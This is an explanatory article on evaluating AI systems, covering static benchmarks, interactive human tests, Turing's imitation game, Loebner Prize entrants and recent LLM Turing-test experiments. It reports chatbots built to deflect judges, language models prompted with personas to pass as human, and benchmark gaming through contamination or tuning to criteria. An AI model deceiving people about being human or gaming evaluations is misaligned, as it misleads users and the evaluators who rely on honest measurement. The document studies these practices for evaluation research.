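# Combining automated scoring with human interaction in evaluating AI systems

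## Automated scores, interactive tests and ways to combine them

Researchers mostly evaluate chatbots, and the large language models behind them, in one of two ways. A program can ask the model a fixed list of questions and mark the answers, or a person can talk with the model while researchers record the outcome. The two methods may give different results even for the same model and the same question.

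In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked people to solve exam questions, some alone and others with a chatbot's help. One question was to find the probability that two marbles drawn without replacement from a bag of four red and six blue have the same colour. Of the 90 ordered ways to draw two marbles, 12 give two reds and 30 give two blues, so the answer is 42/90, or 7/15, the last of the four options. To score a model on this question automatically, a program sends it the whole text, including the options, and compares the letter in the reply with an answer key.

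Now suppose a student types the question from memory and forgets to mention that the first marble stays out of the bag. A chatbot that assumes the marble goes back will calculate (4² + 6²)/10², or 13/25. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is not among the options, so it does not help the student. A more careful chatbot would ask about the missing detail. The automated test cannot reward this, because its version of the question leaves nothing out. Real users often omit relevant details. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a trial of chatbots as medical advisers in which 16 of 30 sampled conversations opened with only part of the relevant information.

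### Static benchmarks and automated scoring

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks given to every system. Chang and colleagues drew their questions from one of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In automated scoring, a fixed rule, a program or another model grades a system's output, with no person judging each case. The rule may be an answer key or a set of checks that computer code has to pass. Essays and advice do not fit such rules, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models.

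Fixed tasks are still the norm. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for such models. Of the papers from the first eight months of 2026, about 95% used fixed tasks and 40.3% used an LLM judge, up from 25.8% in the same months of 2024. The share in which people judged the outputs directly fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. The share with interactive tests rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, but Wang counts any test in which the system's actions affect what happens next, including those where a program navigates a website with no human involved. Wang did not check how accurately the model classified the papers, so the smaller shifts deserve some caution.

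Automated tests are attractive because a fixed question with one reference answer puts every model under the same conditions, and a computer can repeat it as often as needed. Chang and colleagues collected more than 118,000 answers from models working alone, compared with 7,336 conversations between models and people. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of questions needed by borrowing a method from school testing in which the probability of a correct answer is logistic(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones; the logistic function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and, without human involvement, picks the question that will improve the estimate most.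 On MMLU, this method gave better results than random sampling while using a fiftieth as many questions.

In the theory of testing, reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same with other judges, questions or occasions. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what people take it to measure. An answer key makes the marking of the marble question perfectly consistent, but the mark may not indicate how useful the chatbot is to a forgetful student, which is a matter of validity. Hofmann and colleagues treat validity as how well a benchmark predicts a model's behavior outside it. They check whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same ability, which is convenient but doesn't involve users.

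Static benchmarks lose validity in several ways. The test questions and answers may appear in a model's training data, and *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) says this risk grows with the size of models and their training datasets. Developers may also tune a system to the published criteria, as Cohn warns in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter written for the OECD. Both can amount to gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Answer keys also contain mistakes; Cohn cites an estimate of 3.4% wrong labels across ten datasets.

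A benchmark can also fail when no one cheats. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Its designers meant the questions to require common sense. Language models then reached about 90% on one set, and Cohn notes that statistical methods had done far better than anyone anticipated. The score could not show whether the models had common sense or had answered the questions without it.

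Automated tests also use narrow tasks. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) took 120 tasks in which an assistant helps with events as they unfold in a simulated scene, and turned each into a fixed series of images with one short question. Eight models scored higher on the fixed versions, which did part of the task for them. For example, one fixed item asks whether the assistant should interrupt, but nobody would ask it that in a live scene.

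### Interactive tests

In an interactive test, a person exchanges messages with the system and can adapt to its replies. The best-known design is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine by typed text and tries to tell them apart. A person can follow up an evasive answer, misunderstand a good one, or leave out important facts, and the system must respond. The test's designers don't need to foresee these turns. Evaluators can also measure whether the person succeeds or changes their mind.

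Interactive tests are expensive and take time. Chang and colleagues paid each participant $5, plus small bonuses, for a session of about 25 minutes that covered 13 questions. With few cases, chance affects the result more, and the result depends on which people are sampled as well as which questions.

Judges may also disagree with each other. Cohn describes a contest for programs that design levels of the video game Angry Birds, in which human judges rated how fun each level was and the organisers let them decide what "fun" meant. This avoided imposing one person's taste, but a different panel might well have picked another winner. Researchers can at least measure how much results depend on the judges by giving the same tasks to separate groups of people and comparing the results.

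### Grading an answer and using a system

Many papers report a "human evaluation" in which no human used the system. The evaluators only grade its output, for example by reading a finished summary and giving it four out of five. In an interactive test, a person works with the model, for example by writing a summary with its help, rejecting its first attempt and correcting the second. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, point out that standard human evaluation relies on third parties who had no contact with the model. They collected 1,015 records of people working with four models to see what difference interaction makes.

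Outside graders and the people who had worked with the models judged the models' performance on summaries differently. The users were not always the better judges. In a crossword task, they rated one version of GPT-3 as clearly the most helpful, but automated scoring against the solution showed that its help significantly raised the share of correct letters in only one of five puzzles, and that people did worse with it in another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help.

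An LLM judge that reads a transcript is also grading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI agent (a system that can look up and change records on its own). The language model GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. It rated the agent as much more human-like than the customers did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A claim that "humans preferred" a system therefore means little unless readers know whether those humans had used it.

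### Harms that build up over repeated use

The case for interactive testing is strongest when the harm doesn't come from any single answer. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) call these problems interaction harms, and their examples include unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, manipulation and overreliance. Someone who confides in an AI companion every day may change over weeks or months, even though each reply would pass a standard safety test. Some patterns do damage only when repeated. Others, such as a chatbot's claims to have feelings, tend to appear only after several turns, so a test of one question and one answer misses them.

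They also object that a standard list of prompts assumes one universal user, whereas people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adjust their replies to the person they appear to be talking to. Automated scoring examines only the model's output. A program can detect manipulative language in a reply, but evaluators have to measure the effect on the reader to establish whether the language worked.

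Tests with human participants are slow and hard to repeat. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A study of attachment would need months with each participant, and the same person could not then start fresh with a rival product. It might also expose people to the harm being studied. Ibrahim and colleagues accept much of this. They consider controlled studies with people better suited to testing specific hypotheses than to broad evaluation, and they note that current platforms mostly support single sessions. Many interactive tests therefore share a weakness with automated ones, since a 25-minute session is no more able to detect a dependence that takes weeks to form.

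Ibrahim and colleagues propose using experiments with people to establish the link between a behaviour and a harm, then checking for the behaviour with an inexpensive static test. If an experiment showed that a certain kind of flattery makes users rely on bad advice, a program could count instances of that flattery in the output of every later model. This is promising, but it works only as long as the link holds for new models and other groups of users, so someone would have to recheck it from time to time. Ibrahim and colleagues also allow simulated users. They count a test as interactive if it follows an exchange over several turns or measures the effect on users, whether a person or a program runs it.

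### Four ways of combining the two

**Scoring the same items with and without people.** Evaluators can give the marble question both directly to the model and to people who use the model to answer it. AI-alone accuracy is how often the model is right when it receives the whole question. User-AI accuracy is how often a person using the model ends with the right answer. Lee and colleagues measured both with 30 MMLU questions. On the nutrition questions, the model that scored worst alone tied for the best result with users. The sample was tiny, but the comparison isolates the user's effect because the questions stay the same.

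**Correcting automated scores with a sample of human judgements.** Suppose a program marks 10,000 customer-service conversations and passes 60% of them. People then review 200 at random, agreeing with 90% of the passes but also accepting 25% of the failures. The corrected success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 64%. Real discrepancies can be far larger. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, customers counted 70.6% of the conversations that had failed an automatic check of the company's database as successful. Errors that later audits found in the check may explain some of this disagreement, but customers can also be satisfied when the agent has broken the airline's rules. The corrected rate is therefore only as reliable as the human judgements used to calculate it.

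**Replacing some users with simulators checked against real ones.** A user simulator is a language model that plays the human part in a conversation with the system under test. For example, it might ask an airline's agent to change a flight, a thousand times overnight. Zhou and colleagues ran 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks as their human customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be more polite and to supply all the details at once. Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulators also obscure differences between demographic groups. Chang and colleagues found that training a simulator on real conversations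 can help when they tested one on questions kept out of its training. Zhou and colleagues advise comparing systems broadly with simulators, repeating a smaller and varied set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

**Screening automatically before a trial with people.** A health service with twelve candidate chatbots could ask them all a few hundred plain medical questions, drop those that give dangerous answers, and recruit patients to try the remaining two or three. Screening can also find faulty questions. Before their study, Chang and colleagues ran a strong model on the candidate questions and checked by hand every one it got wrong, in case the answer key was incorrect. The automated stage is safer as a minimum standard than as a way of picking the winner, because a health service that kept only the top scorer would drop a model like the one that came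 last on nutrition when tested alone but tied for first when tested with users.

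## Turing's imitation game and the contests based on it

### The game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people and no machine. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, but the man can also claim to be the woman. They communicate by teleprinter, a typewriter connected to another by wire, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance.

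Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the players' sex no longer matters. One of the hidden players, or witnesses, is a human and the other is a machine, and the interrogator has to identify which is which.

The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. In a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland mentions long pauses and plausible mistakes among the tricks a machine could use. Witnesses can boast of their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations.

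Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People often read this as a pass mark of 30% wrong identifications. Copeland argues that the machine's results must be compared with those of the game between the man and the woman. If interrogators are wrong in 40% of those games, they must also be wrong in about 40% of the machine's games for it to pass. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts the same rule.

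### What the design offers for evaluation

Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think, not as a measuring instrument. Even so, it has several features that static benchmarks lack or have only in part.

The interrogator can base each question on the previous answer. In one of Turing's imagined exchanges, a machine has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. A machine that had only memorised a remark about metre would be unable to answer these follow-up questions. In a static benchmark, the next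 question is the same whatever the system has just answered. Even the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues only chooses from a list that people wrote in advance, so it cannot create a new question about what a model meant.

This freedom also makes it hard to prepare answers in advance. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that passes without thinking, by looking up a stored reply to everything an interrogator might type. Copeland answers that the table would have to cover so many possible conversations that no real machine could store it and search it in a reasonable time. Such a table is easy to build for a static benchmark, since ten thousand multiple-choice questions need only ten thousand letters, some of which a model may have picked up in training.

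As a control, a human plays under the same conditions as the machine. The interrogator can see how a person answers the same question, and the organisers can see how often interrogators mistake people for machines. Many static benchmarks come with a human score, but researchers usually measure it separately. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, notes that charts of progress show the human score as a flat line, based on one expert or a sample of people. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, people also supplied the labels that count as correct. A "superhuman" score there means a system agrees with the labellers more often than other people do.

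Because the interrogator doesn't know which witness is the machine, a witness's reputation cannot affect the verdict. Marking with an answer key is just as impartial, since the same answer gets the same mark whoever wrote it, but it works only for answers that can be marked by a rule. People may grade a poem or a piece of advice differently if they know a machine wrote it, and a fixed list of questions doesn't prevent this.

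The players also work against each other. The interrogator looks for the machine's weak points and the machine tries to hide them, so interrogators can ask harder questions as machines improve. The questions in a static benchmark don't change after its release. Hernández-Orallo describes a slower contest around benchmarks, in which developers reach the human score, sometimes through shortcuts in the data, and researchers then replace the test with a harder one. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a set of language tasks, in this way.

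Organisers score the imitation game by counting wrong identifications, so they don't need an answer key. The conversation can therefore include poetry, small talk and other subjects for which a static benchmark would need someone to decide the right answer beforehand. However, the count depends on who plays and what they ask. Hernández-Orallo considers the conversation too open-ended for reliable measurement.

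### The Loebner Prize and entrants built to deflect

Hugh Loebner founded the first regular contest of this kind, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first one, in Boston, from a referee's point of view. Ten judges with no special knowledge of computers talked to six programs and two humans for about seven minutes each. The judges ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. On average, both humans ranked above every program, but five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human.

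The organisers had thought that no program would do well in an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", which is more a style than a topic. When a judge asked for jokes that could lift the clouds, the program produced a stock remark about the weather and then repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed. In whimsical conversation, an irrelevant reply can seem deliberately playful. Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have exposed the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules banned both. Turing's design is hard to game because of the interrogator's freedom, much of which the contest had removed.

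The method of picking out keywords and handing back the user's own statements goes back to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to talk like a psychotherapist. Some users believed they were talking to a person, and the tendency to see more intelligence in a program's replies than there is is now called the ELIZA effect. Kenneth Colby's program PARRY played a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients also give evasive and disconnected answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse".

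The developers of Eugene Goostman gave their chatbot the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and imperfect English, so that judges would excuse gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its grammar. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered something between two and four, maybe three, and then asked about his profession. At an event at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, 33% of the 30 judges judged it to be human after five-minute conversations. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

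Warwick treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, and by that rule Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991. The sample was also small, and with ten of 30 judges convinced, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Goostman had convinced 29% of the judges at a 2012 contest, so the difference between failing and passing was about one judge. The percentage also doesn't separate judges who found the answers convincing from those who made allowances because the program posed as a foreign child.

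Fixed questions can catch some of this deflection. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records how the organisers of a later contest asked every program the same questions and scored each answer before the final. One program earned 2 points for returning a greeting but 0 for replying "really, tell me more" to a question about whether it consented to a recording. A lenient judge might have accepted that reply in a free conversation.

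### Judges who disagree

The 2003 contest had no set topics. Nine judges spent five minutes with each hidden player and gave scores from 1, "definitely a machine", to 5, "definitely a human". The winning program, Jabberwock, averaged 1.928, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. The two humans averaged 3.867 and 3.667, both below 4, "probably a human". Judge 4 gave Jabberwock a 4 and one of the humans a 1.

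In *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry study cases in which judges mistake humans for computers. They call this the confederate effect because contest organisers refer to the hidden humans as confederates. The effect occurred in 1991, when three judges marked a Shakespeare expert as a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much.

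To see whether other people would agree with the judges, Shah and Henry gave 99 children and adults transcripts from 2003. Of the 25 who read Judge 4's conversation with the human, only four thought the human was a machine, while 19 thought Judge 4 was one. Of the 24 who read Judge 4's conversation with Jabberwock, 21 recognised the program. Judge 4 therefore looks like an unusual judge. But 19 of 31 readers agreed with another judge who had taken the same man for a machine, so the man's way of writing probably played a part as well. Shah and Henry picked conversations in which a judge had made a mistake, so their figures cannot show how common such errors are.

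Turing's design relies on the human witness to help the interrogator, but not all witnesses in the contests did. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that when a judge at the 2001 contest typed that a human witness was making mistakes and asked if it was feeling OK, the witness answered, "I need oil." Another judge wondered whether the humans were imitating computers on purpose. Jokes like this make unchanged programs look better by comparison.

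The format also affects the scores. Shah (2009), who helped run several of the contests, links lower scores for programs after 2003 to a switch from single five-minute conversations to paired comparisons of more than twenty minutes. In 2008 the organisers went back to five minutes. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* explains that they used two of Turing's designs: the three-player game for the final and, for the preliminary round, a version from a 1952 radio broadcast in which a jury questions one witness at a time. IOL reported that some judges in the final tried to expose the programs by asking about the day's weather and the financial crisis. The winner, Elbot, still fooled three of the twelve judges.

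### Objections and replies

In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and end its annual publicity campaign. Minsky was criticizing the contest; he had praised Turing's paper in 1967. Other critics object to the test itself. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) argue in *I-athlon* that fooling a judge distracts from the goal of building intelligent systems, and that entrants came to rely on it instead of trying to show intelligence.

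Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that Turing meant the test for machines that had learned to converse, not for machines engineered specifically to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". This shows that Turing was not recommending tricks like Weintraub's, but it is less useful to contest organisers, who cannot tell from a transcript how the developers built the machine. The problem has returned with language models, because researchers often instruct them to adopt a persona for the test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that the results then reflect the deception strategy more than the model's ability to hold a humanlike conversation.

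A machine may also have to hide abilities that people lack. Turing recognized that a machine might think in its own way and still fail, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away through slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one", but added that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. In Copeland's terms, success is arguably a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one. Similarly, a person who breathes unaided is alive, but someone on a ventilator may be alive too.

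That defends the meaning of a pass, but an evaluator still can't interpret a failure, since the system may have failed because it was too good. *Learning to Play* (2026), a recent textbook, goes further and argues that the test discourages high intelligence, because a machine must avoid seeming inhumanly clever. The Shakespeare expert of 1991 was penalized for the same reason. In a chatbot that gives medical advice, humanlike slowness and error would be defects.

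Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a related criticism in their 1995 talk "The Turing Test Considered Harmful". They thought that making human conversation the goal was biased towards one species, and also circular, because the skill was defined only as passing the test. Gonçalves answers that Turing had been content with chess as a first test, and turned to language because critics dismissed chess as bound by rules. On this reading, the 1950 paper is a thought experiment, and its shifting versions of the game are concessions to opponents. Hayes and Ford may therefore have misread Turing, but their criticism still applies to anyone who runs the game as a practical experiment. Gonçalves calls that part of their analysis compelling.

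Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard to be useful. An interrogator can ask about associations that people form over a lifetime of human experience, so even a highly intelligent machine would fail if it had not lived such a life. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, have since passed some versions of the game. French seems to have overestimated the difficulty, at least with ordinary interrogators, but he was right that a machine could be intelligent in a nonhuman way and still fail.

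The verdict also depends on the judge. Hernández-Orallo points out that when a machine fools someone, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. In a 1948 report that also described an early imitation game played with chess moves, Turing wrote that whether people see intelligence in something depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) discusses a reading in which human perception is part of what the game evaluates, which would explain why it has a judge. Gonçalves adds that Turing wanted average interrogators because once experts can explain how a machine does something, they tend to stop calling it intelligent.

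This is a reason to choose ordinary judges, but it does not make them consistent. Turing's game between a man and a woman is more useful here because it tests interrogators on a similar task without a machine. If they choose wrongly in half of those games, they are guessing, and an equal error rate with a machine is no evidence that the machine plays well. Adams and colleagues would rather remove human judges wherever possible. They propose a series of events, like a decathlon, in which programs generate and score the tasks, and systems earn points for rational behaviour whether or not it looks human.

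### The Winograd schema challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed an automated replacement in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history, partly firsthand, since Davis wrote most of the questions. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. For example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" is paired with the same sentence ending in "small". The organisers choose one of the two at random and ask what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy if the sentence ends in "large" and the suitcase if it ends in "small".

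The pairing guards against shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will give the same answer for both halves, so it will be right exactly half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque also ruled out questions that word associations could solve. For example, a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast would be unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People should get almost every question right. Each question has two possible answers and is marked against a key, so a program can't gain points by impressing a judge with a persona or a joke. Levesque expected the test to be trivial to mark and difficult to game.

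The challenge remained difficult for programs for some years. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance, and the organisers cancelled the next one, planned for 2018, for lack of entrants. In May 2019, Kocijan and other researchers reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions with a language model that had first been trained on large amounts of text. By November, another team had reached 90.1%.

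Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Kocijan and colleagues now agree that success on the schemas is not a proxy for common sense. They also admit that it was hard to check whether a question obeyed Levesque's rules. To show that two words rarely occur together, for example, someone has to decide which texts to search. Davis could write only three or so schemas an hour, and rejected several because no wording sounded natural. The challenge still depended on human judgement, but to write the questions instead of to mark the answers.

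In 2013 Charles Ortiz and several other researchers suggested that systems should also have to explain their answers. That would have restored part of the conversation. A judge who hears that the trophy is too large can ask whether a bigger suitcase would help, but Levesque's format doesn't allow follow-up questions.

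## The three-party Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

The Loebner contests had so few judges that one unusual judge could change the result. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since run the imitation game as a controlled experiment, with hundreds of interrogators, random assignment and preregistered hypotheses. Their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two experiments with five-minute games, and their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a third with fifteen-minute games.

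### How the games worked

For the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and could send each witness one message at a time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Nobody told them whether they were right. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median of eight messages, so an interrogator typically got about four replies from a witness.

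The AI witnesses were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, the rule-based program from the 1960s. All three models received a short prompt saying that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also contained the rules of the game, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the current psychology courses. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer version, the persona prompt, which also told them to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed every reply according to the length of the messages, so that interrogators couldn't identify the machine by its speed.

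A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
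| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

In the third experiment, 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games. Interrogators could not stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

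### What counts as a pass

Interrogators who can't tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine about half the time, so Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A poor experiment can easily miss a real difference and let a machine pass. If interrogators pick a machine in 7 games out of 20, for example, it passes, because guessing would produce a result that low about 13% of the time and the shortfall isn't statistically significant. At the same rate over 200 games, it would clearly fail. More games wouldn't help if interrogators clicked at random, since any machine would then pass.

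Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were careless or too few. In either case, ELIZA would also have won about half its games. It won only 31 of 133, significantly fewer than half in each group, so the interrogators could tell a human from a machine and the experiment was large enough to show it.

The check is coarse, because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, is so much weaker than a modern model that even an insensitive test can detect it. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its games against Prolific workers, which was neither significantly below 50% nor significantly above ELIZA's 27%. The 76 games were too few to show whether the model was closer to a person or to ELIZA. LLaMa's 45% against undergraduates has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%, so the students' true rate of picking out the human may have been as high as 64%.

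*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats ELIZA's wins as a sign that something was wrong with the setting. If every mistake about ELIZA came from guessing, nearly half of the verdicts would have to be guesses, since half of all guesses are right. Jones and Bergen accept that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive. But they found in the transcripts that many interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which those interrogators didn't expect from an AI. These interrogators were thinking about the question but had the wrong idea of how chatbots behave.

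GPT-4.5's result with the persona is stronger because it doesn't depend on failing to find a difference from chance. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, and random guessing would only have moved it closer to 50%. However, the two witnesses were still distinguishable, since anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would have found the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and some people fit that idea better than others, so if two humans competed, one might also win most of the time. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

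### Two parties or three

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used this design with 500 people, who each played one game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-4 passed by the 50% rule, but real people were judged human significantly more often, so the interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people to some extent. With equal numbers of GPT-4 and human witnesses, they would have been right in (67% + 46%)/2, or 56.5%, of games.

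The 50% mark means little in a two-party test because the result depends on how readily judges answer "human". A judge who calls every witness a machine will catch all the machines, and one who calls every witness human will catch none, although neither can tell people from machines. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that one witness is human and the other is a machine and must choose between them, so general suspicion doesn't help or harm the machine. The interrogator can also compare the machine's answers with a real person's instead of guessing what a person would say.

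In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria tested the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two-party and three-party formats. When the model had a persona, 18 of 41 people (44%) identified it in a single chat, and 22 of 31 (71%) did so when they could talk to a human at the same time. Without the persona, the figures were 68% and 93%. The formats also differed in other ways. The three-party games lasted five minutes instead of two, began with a quiz to exclude inattentive players, and paid the interrogator and witness a bonus for a correct identification. Every witness in the single chats was a machine, so any tendency to answer "human" lowered the identification rate. The experiment supports the view that the three-party test as a whole is harder for a machine, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the comparison with a human.

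The two-party design is easier to organise. It also stops a machine from benefiting when a human witness jokes about needing oil, as one did at the 2001 Loebner contest.

### The persona prompt

GPT-4.5's win rate was twice as high with the persona prompt as without it. Prompts had mattered as much in an earlier two-party test, which Jones and Bergen ran publicly online and described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, although the 6% comes from only 18 games. Prompts that asked for more spelling and grammar mistakes generally did better. The score therefore measures a model and a prompt together, and a failure with one prompt is little evidence of what the model could do with another.

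The most successful prompt of 2023 told GPT-4 to be young and a little silly, to type carelessly, and to admit that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. *A Rigorous Turing Test* compares such instructions with Eugene Goostman's persona. Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs some instructions, just as ELIZA needed rules written by a person, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. They also argue that a persona helps less in a three-party test. An excuse for ignorance may make a machine seem plausible, but the machine wins only if it seems more human than the real person it is compared with.

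That is a fair answer to the comparison with Goostman, but the contest was still uneven. Before the main experiments, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven models and kept the combinations that worked best, while the human witnesses had no coaching. They then tested their choice on new participants, so a lucky result in the first trial could not inflate the win rates. The win rates are good estimates of what these models can do with a well-chosen prompt, which is what matters to someone worried about fraud, but they are less informative about how the models behave by default.

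In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes between appearing human and working out how to appear human. The models of 2025 could appear human when told how, but the results without the persona suggest that they were worse at working out how to do it.

### How much depends on who plays

LLaMa with the persona won 45.4% of its games against undergraduates and 64.7% against Prolific workers, a gap of 19 points. The standard error of each win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of games, or 4.8 points for the undergraduates and 4.1 for the Prolific workers. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 4.8² + 4.1², or about 6 points. A gap three times its standard error would rarely arise by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 32 points.

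Jones and Bergen would have reported that LLaMa did slightly but not significantly worse than people if they had recruited only undergraduates, and that it seemed significantly more human than people if they had recruited only Prolific workers. The model was the same for both groups, and the prompts differed only in details such as the course list. All six systems had lower win rates against the undergraduates.

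The undergraduates may have been better judges. They averaged 21 years old, against 39 for the Prolific workers, and asked more questions about logic and maths, but they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question. However, the human witnesses differed too. Two students at the same university can ask each other about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang, and researchers at UC San Diego suggest this common ground as a reason for the students' higher accuracy. The gap in accuracy therefore reflects differences between the two groups as a whole, not just the interrogators' skill.

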